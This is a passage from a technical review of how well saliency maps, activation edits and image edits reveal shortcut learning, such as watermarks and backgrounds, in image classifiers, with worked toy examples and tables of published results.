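In the horse study, Lapuschkin and colleagues also gave one of the tagged pictures to a neural network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on PASCAL VOC. Its map highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag changed neither its answer nor its map. The two models were about equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Both received the same conspicuous tag, so its visibility alone can't explain why only the Fisher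 vector classifier's map highlighted it. But the models work very differently, and the researchers used different relevance rules for each, so the maps could have differed for other reasons too.

### One watermark and three training sets

A stricter test compares networks of the same design that differ only in how watermarks were distributed in their training data. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. They made three versions of the data, using a translucent logo with text at the top of the image as the watermark. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it gave no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks.

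They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version and tested each one on all three. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
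| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the confounded networks relied on the watermark. The balanced networks did equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made attribution maps for every test picture, once with the watermark and once without. They used deconvolution (the reverse projection that Zeiler and Fergus introduced), integrated gradients, gradient SHAP, and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. LRP-ε is the basic rule, and LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions separately. They took the absolute value of each score, averaged over the colour channels and calculated the relative importance of the watermark:

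RIW = (average score of the watermark's pixels) / (average score of all pixels).

An RIW of 2 means that the watermark's pixels received twice the average importance. For pictures without a watermark, the formula uses the pixels where the watermark would have been. These are the averages for cats, and the averages for dogs were mostly slightly lower.

| Method | Confounded training, watermark shown | Balanced training, watermark shown | No watermarks in training, watermark shown | Watermark not shown, all networks |
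|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06–1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03–1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03–1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08–1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99–1.13 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
| Raw pixel values | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 |

The networks that had never seen a watermark in training highlighted it most. If the maps mainly reflected what the networks had learned, the confounded networks would have had the highest values. They would also have given the region extra importance when it was empty, because a missing watermark pointed to a cat, but their values there stayed close to 1. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied from picture to picture.

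Across all the networks, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in RIW, depending on the method. When only the confounded and balanced networks were compared, the difference in their training data explained only 2% to 3%.

The edge filter is a control that does not use the network. It multiplies each pixel by four and subtracts its four neighbours, so it gives large values at sharp edges and zero in uniform areas. Its RIW was close to that of several attribution methods, and its maps looked similar to theirs. Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends more on salience (how much a structure stands out in the picture) than on informativeness (how well the structure predicted the label in training).

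### Reversing the colour scale

Salience could mean bright pixels or sharp edges. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues stored the photographs on a reversed scale, with 0 as the lightest value and 1 as the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures and the networks' performance were essentially unchanged. But gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's region less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance.

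For integrated gradients, the baseline accounts for much of this reversal. The default baseline is an image of zeros, which is black on the usual scale and white on the reversed one. A pale watermark pixel with a brightness of 0.9 differs from black by 0.9 but from white by only 0.1, and its attribution scales with that difference. Both maps can be correct, since one measures the pixel's contribution relative to black and the other relative to white. But someone who treats a bright spot as evidence of a shortcut could reach opposite conclusions about two networks that perform almost identically.

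In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. They trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs, stored as separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. The AUROC of these networks fell from 0.97 on confounded data to 0.64 on balanced data, so this shortcut was much stronger than the watermark.

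With every method except deconvolution, the lightness channel received more importance in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whatever the training data. Confounded training widened this gap, especially for LRP-αβ. Deconvolution, which does not multiply by the pixel's value, showed no such gap for networks trained without the confound. For the confounded networks, it gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures, as a method should if it reflects what the network learned. But deconvolution still highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network, so avoiding that multiplication does not fully solve the problem.

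### Features that cancel noise

A network can also use a watermark without treating it as a sign of either animal. A translucent watermark changes the colour of the fur beneath it, so the network might estimate the watermark from pixels where it is clearly visible and subtract its effect elsewhere. A feature used this way is a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the label but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

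Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate this with two inputs. The label z is 1 or −1, and η is noise that is independent of the label. The inputs are

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η,

so x₁ − x₂ equals z exactly. The table shows the possible cases if the noise is either 0 or 3.

| Label z | Noise η | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
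|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

If all four cases are equally common, x₂ alone predicts the label no better than chance. The best single cut-off on x₁ is right 75% of the time, and the difference between x₁ and x₂ is always right. In the second row, exact attribution with a baseline of zero gives 4 points to x₁ and −3 to x₂. In absolute values, x₂ receives 43% of the attribution, although it has no association with the label.

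The output relies on x₂, because changing x₂ alone changes the output. But x₂ is not a shortcut, since it doesn't predict the label, and the classifier works just as well if the noise disappears from both inputs. The same can happen inside a network. In the hypothetical readout h1 − 4·h3, the unit h3 responds only to the background, and subtracting 4·h3 removes the background from h1. On data where bird and background are independent, h3 is a suppressor.

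Wilming and colleagues also derived the best weights for noise that follows a normal distribution. If the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, then

w₂ = −(c × s₁ / s₂) × w₁.

The suppressor therefore gets some weight whenever the noise is correlated, and most of the methods they analysed assigned it importance, including tests that remove or shuffle a feature and measure the increase in error. Such tests are a common way to evaluate attribution maps, so a map can score higher for highlighting a suppressor. One method avoids crediting the suppressor by using the covariance between each input and the output, which in the example is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

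*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods which credit suppressors can't identify confounding, because they don't separate features associated with the label from those that aren't. But checking each feature's association with the label can miss useful features, because variables can carry information together that none of them carries alone, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out. For example, if a label depends on whether exactly one of two marks is present, each mark by itself may be unrelated to the label, but a classifier needs both.

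Suppression does not explain the main result of Clark and colleagues. The balanced networks, which had learned to cope with watermarks, highlighted them less than networks that had never seen one, whereas suppression should have led them to highlight watermarks more.

### Comparing maps with those of a random network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test of whether attribution maps depend on the network at all. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively, or one layer at a time. If a method produces much the same map afterwards, the map can't show what the network learned. A related check compares the maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

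Some popular methods did badly. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on the network's weights or training data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that backpropagate gradients unmodified were sensitive to the weights.

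The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation check on this task because its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of a random network. Researchers still use the check. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM maps lost their sharp focus on the hand after randomisation and did not simply trace outlines.

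A random network differs from a trained one in almost every way, so this test is fairly easy to pass. Clark and colleagues used a harder test, because all their networks could recognise cats and dogs and differed mainly in the role of the watermark. Integrated gradients does not modify gradients, and its results change when the weights are randomised, yet it gave the watermark similar importance in the confounded and balanced networks.

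### How far the salience result reaches

Clark and colleagues describe attributions as "largely independent of the actual model", but their figures support a weaker claim. They found that training explained 2% to 3% of the variance when pictures with and without a watermark were pooled. Half of these pictures had no watermark, and the large difference between the two halves adds to the total variance. The published means and standard errors imply that, among watermarked pictures alone, whether training was confounded or balanced explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variance, depending on the method. With LRP-αβ, adding the watermark to a cat picture raised its RIW by 1.10 in the confounded networks and 0.79 in the balanced ones. With integrated gradients, the increases were 0.78 and 0.69.

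These differences are real, but they are little help to someone who has no balanced counterpart to compare their network with. An RIW of 1.9 could come from a network that relies on the watermark or from one trained without it.

Taking absolute values probably hid part of the difference. The balanced networks performed equally well whether most watermarks were on dogs or spread evenly, which suggests that the watermark did not push their answers consistently towards either animal. If so, positive and negative scores within the watermark could largely cancel in a signed total, but they add up in a total of absolute values. Signs can also show which answer a cue supports. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) added bold watermarks mostly to smiling faces and fainter ones mostly to other faces. In signed LRP maps, a bold watermark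 counted in favour of "smiling" and against "not smiling".

The watermark was also a weaker cue than the animal. A classifier that used only the watermark would reach an AUROC of 0.80 on the confounded data, compared with about 0.90 for networks that could use only the animals. A correct map should therefore have assigned substantial credit to the animal as well. This objection applies less to the lightness experiment, where the shortcut had a much larger effect on performance. It does not apply to the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who assigned labels by coin toss so that the planted cue was the only useful one. Attribution methods still failed to focus on that cue consistently.

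The experiments covered one simple type of convolutional network and did not include Grad-CAM or plain gradients. Clark and colleagues used default settings, and tuning might have helped. They reply that users can't tune a method to find a shortcut they don't know about.

Watermarks also affected the networks trained without them. The AUROC of these networks fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half of each class had the watermark, and to 0.85 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. This suggests that the unfamiliar watermark shifted their outputs toward "cat". *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. By that definition, a faithful map for these networks should highlight the watermark, but it would mislead a user who took it as evidence of a shortcut learned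 in training. Some of the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found with planted cues in 2022 could have the same cause.

### Evidence that maps do differ between networks

Differences between maps of the same image were much larger in other experiments. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) pasted objects onto scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The object was irrelevant to the scene network's task, like the watermark in balanced training. The table shows the average score inside the object's outline for the ResNet50 networks.

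| Method | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.090 | 0.019 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.076 | 0.029 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.754 | 0.261 |

The object was equally conspicuous to both networks, so its salience can't explain these differences. Li and colleagues also compared the scene network's maps with and without the object. With integrated gradients, adding the object increased that region's importance in only 11% of the pictures, compared with the 50% expected from random maps. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adding an irrelevant watermark usually raised the region's importance. The results may differ partly because Li and colleagues seem to have kept negative scores. Their two tasks also differed far more than confounded and balanced training do, since the object alone determined the correct answer for one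 network and was irrelevant to the other.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a simpler demonstration, using automobile pictures with a white square added in the corner. For the network trained on these pictures, a gradient map peaked on the square in 96% of marked test images, and Grad-CAM did so in 100%. For a network trained without the square, the maps rarely peaked there. For the network that had learned the shortcut, Grad-CAM still peaked in the empty corner in 92% of clean images. Salience can't account for that result, because nothing stands out in an empty corner. But the square was an easy cue in a fixed place, and Grad-CAM's coarse maps may always favour some positions.

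Saliency maps can depend on a model's training without measuring how strongly the model relies on a shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to distinguish zebras from horses with different proportions of watermarked images, then ranked 12 image segments by their average LRP score. As the proportion rose above 25%, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5. Over the same range, the accuracy gap between watermarked and clean test images grew from 3.6% to 50%, at which point the network was using only the watermark. The watermark could therefore rank highly whether it had a minor effect on accuracy or the network depended on it completely.

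No direct reply to Clark and colleagues seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (October 2026) still describes detecting shortcuts through attribution as "well established". Other papers use stricter controls. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) accepts a heatmap only if it outperforms the best trivial control under more than one way of altering the image. No heatmap method passed on one detector, which labelled 96 of 100 edited frames as real, but most of the same methods passed on another. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how three networks rank the regions of an image: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute. The comparison provides a reference that a single map lacks, but someone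 must already suspect an attribute and have labels for it.

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a detector to treat horses as anomalies among ImageNet pictures. Its heatmaps also highlighted the horse tags, along with bars, grids and fences. All of these have sharp edges, so the heatmaps alone can't rule out that the tags were highlighted because they stand out visually. The edited photographs provide evidence about the Fisher vector classifier that does not depend on a heatmap.

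## What do edits to images and activations establish that heatmaps do not?

Removing a highlighted region can show that the network's accuracy did not depend on it. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) scored each image patch in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet by how closely it matched the network's summary token. The highest scores fell mostly on the background, so a heatmap of them would suggest that the network recognised objects by their surroundings. But masking the highest-scoring patches, up to 70% of the image, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it. Masking the same share of low-scoring patches cut accuracy by up to 60%.

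A unit passes a shortcut from the image to the answer only if the cue in the image changes the unit's activation and that change affects the output. Researchers test the first condition by editing the image and the second by editing the activation.

### Swapping the object and the background independently

A crossed design changes the object and the background separately. Researchers place both types of bird on both backgrounds and record a unit's activation for all four combinations. Suppose an invented unit r has these average activations:

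| | Water | Land | Effect of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Landbird | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Effect of waterbird | 2 | 1 | |

The background effect is the average of 7 and 6, which is 6.5. The bird effect is the average of 2 and 1, which is 1.5.

The interaction measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the other:

interaction = (9 − 2) − (7 − 1) = 1.

A water background adds one point more when the bird is a waterbird than when it is a landbird. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison, a difference of differences, to test whether the effect of moving visual information to a new position depends on the object already there.

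Shapley values give the same two effects if the baseline is a landbird on land. We can turn that picture into a waterbird on water by changing the background and the bird in either order. Changing the background first adds 6, and then changing the bird adds 2. Changing the bird first adds 1, and then changing the background adds 7. The averages are 6.5 for the background and 1.5 for the bird, which add up to the full increase of 8.

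The measured effect of changing one thing at a time depends on the starting picture. Starting from a waterbird on water, removing the water lowers the activation by 7 and replacing the bird lowers it by 2. These drops add up to 9, one more than the total difference, because each includes the interaction. Starting from a landbird on land, adding water raises the activation by 6 and replacing the bird raises it by 1. These add up to only 7 because neither includes the interaction. The discrepancy is small here, but if a feature activates only when both a bird and water are present, removing either one eliminates the whole activation.

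### Switching off or replacing an activation

Ablation tests the second link. Researchers set a unit to a fixed value, run the rest of the network as usual and check whether the output changes. Le and colleagues used one form of ablation when they cut neurons with high spurious scores.

The choice of fixed value can change the conclusion. Suppose the network's score is r + 3b, where b is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and the network outputs "waterbird" when the score exceeds 6. The average of r over the four pictures is 4.75.

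| Image | r | Original score | Score with r = 0 | Score with r = 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 9 | 12 | 3 | 7.75 |
| Landbird on water | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4.75 |
| Waterbird on land | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7.75 |
| Landbird on land | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.75 |

The original network misclassifies both birds on mismatched backgrounds. Setting r to its average or to zero shows that the output depends on r. With r at its average, the network classifies all four pictures correctly, so the rest of the network can distinguish the birds. With r at zero, it outputs "landbird" every time, which a researcher might mistake for an inability to recognise waterbirds without r.

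Replacing an activation, also known as activation patching, copies the unit's value from one image into the network's processing of another. If we process a waterbird on land but copy r from the same bird on water, the score rises from 5 to 12. Changing the background in the picture would have had exactly the same effect, so r carries the background's entire influence on this score. Researchers often express the result as a fraction:

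restored effect = (score after copying − original score) / (score of the source image − original score).

Here the fraction is 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it can also be negative or greater than 1, which indicates that the copied state interacts with the rest of the network. The paper describes the evidence as strongest when replacement restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect holds for new examples. Copying unrelated states is a useful control.

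The source image should differ from the target only in the cue. If it also showed a different bird, the copied value would reflect both changes. Researchers should also compare the effect of copying the value with the effect of editing the picture. With the readout h1 − 4·h3 from the earlier toy network, copying h1 from a picture with water raises the score by 4, but changing the picture's background leaves it unchanged because the change in h3 cancels the change in h1.

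Replacing a token can also reveal information it carries from elsewhere in the image. Huang and Chang took the token for a small square from a picture of the square alone and copied it into the network's processing of a picture that also contained a rectangle. When they did this in the middle layers, the network's count changed from two to one. The square looked the same in both pictures, so the difference between its tokens must have come from the rest of the image. A heatmap of the token's position would have highlighted the square instead.

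*V-SEAM* (2025) edits both images and activations to study models that answer questions about images. It changes an object, an attribute or a relation in the picture, then replaces activations to find which parts of the model restore the correct answer.

### Selecting units by their contribution

Testing every unit separately is slow, and the most active units may have little effect on the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, therefore group units by their contributions to the output instead of their activations. A simple estimate of unit j's contribution is

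C_j = h_j × ∂y/∂h_j,

where h_j is the unit's activation and y is the network's highest class score. For their main results, they used a version of integrated gradients with ten steps. An active unit has a contribution of zero if the output ignores it and a negative one if it lowers the score.

Contribution decomposition (CODEC) finds groups of channels that tend to support an answer together. The researchers calculated the contributions of each channel in a ResNet-50 for 50,000 ImageNet pictures and kept the positive ones. For each layer they studied, they trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these contributions from recurring patterns called modes, each of which is one such group of channels.

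To test a mode, Melander and colleagues either removed its most prominent channels or kept only those channels. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely linked to "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise black widows but not other classes. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, fewer channels had to be removed to eliminate a class when they were chosen from modes based on contributions rather than activations. Removing a group of modes linked to dogs in the later layers left the network unable to classify dogs, again with little effect on other classes.

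The effects were weaker in a vision transformer, ViT-B. Removing a whole attention or feed-forward layer from one block reduced performance by only about 10%, since information can bypass that layer. In the deeper half of the network, removing the channels most prominent in a class's activation mode reduced performance on other classes more than on that class. Melander and colleagues suggest that some units represent a class while suppressing it in the output. A probe would show that such units encode the class but not that they suppress it.

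They describe a contribution as "a direct causal measure", but it is an attribution calculated from gradients. The causal evidence comes from removing channels, which tests only the second link. Contribution maps for modes linked to "violin" highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands. Hands would be a shortcut cue for violins, but removing those channels shows only that the answer depends on the channels. Showing that the answer depends on the hands would require editing the hands in the picture.

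### Adding noise to objects and backgrounds

Many experiments edit the image and measure the output without examining any units in between. In their RIVAL10 study, Moayeri and colleagues added random noise to either the object or the background, at seven strengths and ten times per image. They froze each network and fitted only a new readout for the ten classes. Every network exceeded 90% accuracy on clean images.

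Raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare because some networks tolerate noise better than others. Moayeri and colleagues therefore calculated relative foreground sensitivity:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)),

where a_bg is accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg is accuracy with a noisy object and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. If the two accuracies are 80% and 60%, RFS is 0.33. If they are 95% and 75%, the gap is the same but RFS is 0.67. A negative value means that noise on the background did more damage.

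Networks trained to match images with captions or with altered copies of themselves were less sensitive to the object, relative to the background, than comparable networks trained with labels. As the noise got stronger, this relative sensitivity to the object rose in transformers but stayed roughly constant in ResNets. Ships were often harder to recognise with noise on the background than with noise on the ship itself. Adding equal noise to every pixel puts more total noise into larger regions, but the results were similar when the researchers corrected for this.

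They also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and refitted the readouts on the new pictures. Only the transformers' representations still supported high accuracy. This suggests that removing the background also disrupted how the other networks represented the unchanged object. A loss of accuracy on grey backgrounds can therefore overstate how much a network uses the background as a cue.

### Removing one patch at a time

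Vision transformers process an image as a list of patches, so researchers can remove a patch without replacing it. Convolutional networks need a substitute, which can cause new errors. *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) shows masked photographs in which a ResNet-50 mistook a hen for a spotlight and a brambling, a small finch, for a crossword puzzle. Vision transformers that skipped the masked patches still classified these photographs correctly.

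Their test deletes each of an image's 196 patches in turn and records the change in the network's confidence in the correct class. It then compares the patches outside the object's bounding box with those inside, using two versions of a "token spuriosity index":

A-TSI = (average influence outside) / (average influence inside)

M-TSI = (largest influence outside) / (largest influence inside)

A value above 1 means the patches outside the box had more influence. The table gives averages for pictures that all three networks classified correctly. The networks have the same design, but DINO initially learned by matching the outputs of two copies of itself, and MAE initially learned by reconstructing hidden patches. Small objects have boxes that cover at most 40 patches.

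| Training method | A-TSI | M-TSI | M-TSI, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| DINO | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| MAE | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

In most of these pictures, the object mattered more than its surroundings. There were large exceptions, such as "space bar", which had an average M-TSI of 4.99 in the network trained with labels. Pictures in that class look almost identical to those of typewriter keyboards, so the influential patches may show other keys. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, the published version, acknowledges that the index measures reliance on anything outside the box, whether or not it is a shortcut.

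The two versions also define influence differently. The 2025 version measures only how much deleting a patch changes confidence, while the published version also records whether confidence rises or falls. A patch that lowers confidence in the correct class can therefore have a large influence in the 2025 version and a negative one in the published version.

This test, like covering one patch at a time, can miss a cue that fills many patches, so both indices could be low even for a network that relies heavily on water. The published version notes that the effect of deleting one patch from a complete image is only one term in that patch's Shapley value, with a weight of 1/196.

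The test works better for compact cues. In several pictures, the patches covering a watermark had the most influence, which is stronger evidence of reliance than a gradient map highlighting the same spot. But deleting these patches also removes the part of the photograph under the watermark. Even if the watermark itself caused the effect, the network may not have learned it as a shortcut, since watermarks also affected Clark and colleagues' networks whose training images had none.

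Kang and colleagues compared their maps with Grad-CAM by removing the 20 patches each method ranked highest. For the network trained with labels, confidence fell by 0.20 with their ranking and 0.11 with Grad-CAM's. This test favours their method because it already ranks patches by the effect of deleting them.

### Changing backgrounds, viewpoints and sizes

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background. They then varied each of the resulting 33,000 pictures, for example by changing the viewpoint or object size. They tested 18 CLIP-type models, which choose the class whose name best matches the image. One standard CLIP model was on average 23.8 percentage points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Its accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell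 by more than 50 points for others.

A drop in accuracy doesn't show what caused the errors. Agarwal and colleagues grouped similar patches, prevented the model from attending to one group at a time, and measured how much this weakened the match between the image and the model's predicted class. They counted an error as background-driven if the influential groups overlapped mainly with the background.

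The table shows results for a large CLIP model trained on the DataComp dataset. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that were driven by the background.

| Change to the picture | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors among all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| New background and viewpoint | 30.3% | 17.1% | 11.9% |
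| New background and object size | 32.6% | 30.2% | 20.4% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that changing the size makes models rely more on the background, whereas changing the viewpoint mostly exposes a general lack of robustness. They base their conclusion about viewpoint on the share of errors driven by the background, which barely changed. But as a share of all pictures, background-driven errors doubled when the viewpoint changed. Most of the additional errors had other causes, such as confusion between similar animals.

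Blocking attention provides better evidence than a gradient map because it changes what the model can use. But the label "background-driven" still depends on overlap with a mask, which can't identify the cue. The editing model may also have altered the objects or left artefacts, so the new backgrounds may not explain all of the drop in accuracy. Regenerating each object on its usual background with the same editing model would control for this.

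### Varying how often a shortcut appears

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, measure how much a classifier depends on a named concept, such as smiling. A second network, SigLIP, finds 50 pictures that match the concept and identifies the relevant patches. The method hides those patches and calculates

attribution = M(x) − M(x̃),

where M(x) is the classifier's probability for the class on the original picture and M(x̃) is its probability on the masked copy. They average this difference over the pictures and divide it by its standard deviation, so concepts with inconsistent effects score lower.

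The method agreed better than its competitors with reference scores on face and object photographs, but the researchers had also produced those scores by masking pictures. For a more independent check, they planted a shortcut by adding a coloured block to a fixed place in the training images, with a different colour for each class. They trained separate classifiers with the block in 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the images. As the block becomes more common, a classifier can rely less on the real concepts, so the average size of the concept attributions should fall along with accuracy on pictures without the block.

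The table shows the correlation between the two across the 11 classifiers, and a strong positive value is good. Besides TCAV, the comparison includes post-hoc concept bottleneck models (PCBMs), which are simpler models that imitate the classifier using only named concepts.

| Method | Faces (CelebA) | Objects and scenes (COCO-Stuff) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
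| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM with CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Tokas and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they correlated the attributions with accuracy on clean pictures or with that accuracy minus accuracy on pictures with the block. Both should fall as the model relies more on the block, so the correlation should have the same sign either way.

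Only Hide and Seek had a strong positive correlation on both datasets. This makes sense, because a classifier that ignores smiles should not react when a smile disappears. But the test averages over all concepts, so it can't show whether the method ranks individual concepts correctly. A user would see the attributions shrink only by comparing several classifiers, and would still not know which cue had replaced the real concepts, because the block was not on the list of concepts.

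### When the edit itself changes the answer

An edit should change only the cue, but most edits change other things too. *Hide and Seek* offers seven ways to fill a masked area. Blurring the area keeps much of its average colour, while filling it with black removes the colour but leaves a conspicuous patch. The method selects the fill that best removes the concept from SigLIP's representation, but the classifier may respond to that fill differently. Filling an irrelevant area of the same size in the same way would show how much the fill itself affects the classifier. For pasted birds, researchers can move the bird from one water scene to another. If the activation changes as much as it does when the bird moves to land, the water doesn't explain the change.

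Some cues don't occupy a region of the image that can be removed. Tokas and colleagues exclude abstract concepts such as lighting because their method can't mask them. Blur is easier to add, but blurring a sharp background also removes detail, so a change in the output could come from the blur or from the loss of a recognisable object. Sharpening a blurred photograph has the opposite problem, because the software has to add detail that the photograph doesn't contain.

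Removal also cannot reveal a cue that is already missing. Bacha and George's network mistook sheep for cows because a red square was absent, and adding the square to such a picture would reveal the cause.

Edits to activations can create states that never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can happen even when every copied value is normal by itself. If a class's representations fill a circle of radius R, combining one coordinate from each of two points on the edge can produce a point √2 × R from the centre, outside the circle.

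Two invented units, u1 = 4s + b and u2 = 4s − b, show how this can mislead. The network outputs "waterbird" when u1 − u2 exceeds 1. A landbird on land gives (0, 0) and a landbird on water gives (4, 4), so the network classifies both correctly. Copying only u1 from the second picture into the first gives (4, 0), a difference of 4, so the network outputs "waterbird" although neither picture contains one. Changing the background in the picture never changes this network's output, so a researcher who concluded from the copying result that water makes it output "waterbird" would be wrong.

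Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of editing activations in language models, including reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, in which case the result may support the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason.

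Researchers can check whether edited activations are realistic by comparing them with the natural variation between inputs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for a language model and found that its edits stayed within the normal range. Edits at a neighbouring position shifted the activations by a similar amount but had a very different effect on the output, so general disruption couldn't explain the result. In the bird example, the check would have to consider both units together, because 4 and 0 are each normal values but u1 − u2 is normally 0 or 2.

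## Does correcting the identified representation end the model's reliance on the shortcut?

Ablation tests a direction by changing an activation while the network processes an image, and correction makes such a change permanent. Correction also tests the diagnosis, because if the direction carries the shortcut to the output, the corrected network should become more accurate on images where the cue is misleading. Projection and reliance penalties act on a chosen direction, so someone must first identify where the shortcut is. Refitting the readout can also improve accuracy, but it doesn't require this step.

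### Removing a direction

Let v be a vector of length 1 that points along the suspected direction. Projection removes this component from the representation z:

z′ = z − (v·z)v.

In the invented classifier with u1 = 4s + b and u2 = 4s − b, changing the background s moves both units equally, so v = (1, 1)/√2. Projecting out v turns a waterbird on water from (5, 3) into (1, −1), which is also the representation of a waterbird on land. Landbirds on either background become (0, 0). A readout can therefore still tell waterbirds from landbirds, but can no longer detect the background.

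Anders and colleagues used this operation in Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). They identify images that contain the cue, for example by spectral relevance analysis, and find v by training a linear classifier, as TCAV does. The projective version of ClArC then inserts a layer that computes

z′ = z − (v·z)v + (v·r)v,

where r is the average representation of images without the cue. Every image now has the same value along v, and that value is typical of clean images, so the later layers may need no retraining.

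The augmentative version sets r to the average of images with the cue, so every image seems to contain it. The later layers then need more training, because at first they tend to assign every image to the class that had the cue. Adding a cue can be easier to model than removing one, since an opaque watermark, for example, destroys the pixels underneath.

Projection preserves the rest of the representation only if everything else the network needs is at right angles to v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. The assumption fails if v is estimated from data in which bird and background always match. The difference between the average waterbird, (5, 3), and the average landbird, (0, 0), mixes the two features. Projecting it out leaves only a multiple of b − s, which depends on the background as strongly as on the bird. To find the right direction, researchers need images in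 which the cue varies while the label stays the same.

### What an improvement in accuracy proves

The first invented network had h1 = b + 4s, h2 = 2b and the score 1.5·h1 + 0.5·h2, and it classified an image as a waterbird when the score exceeded 4.25. Holding h1 at its training average of 2.5 gives every landbird a score of 3.75 and every waterbird 4.75. Worst-group accuracy rises from zero to 100%, which confirms that the shortcut ran through h1. But h1 also contains the bird feature b, so the improvement does not show that h1 carried only the shortcut.

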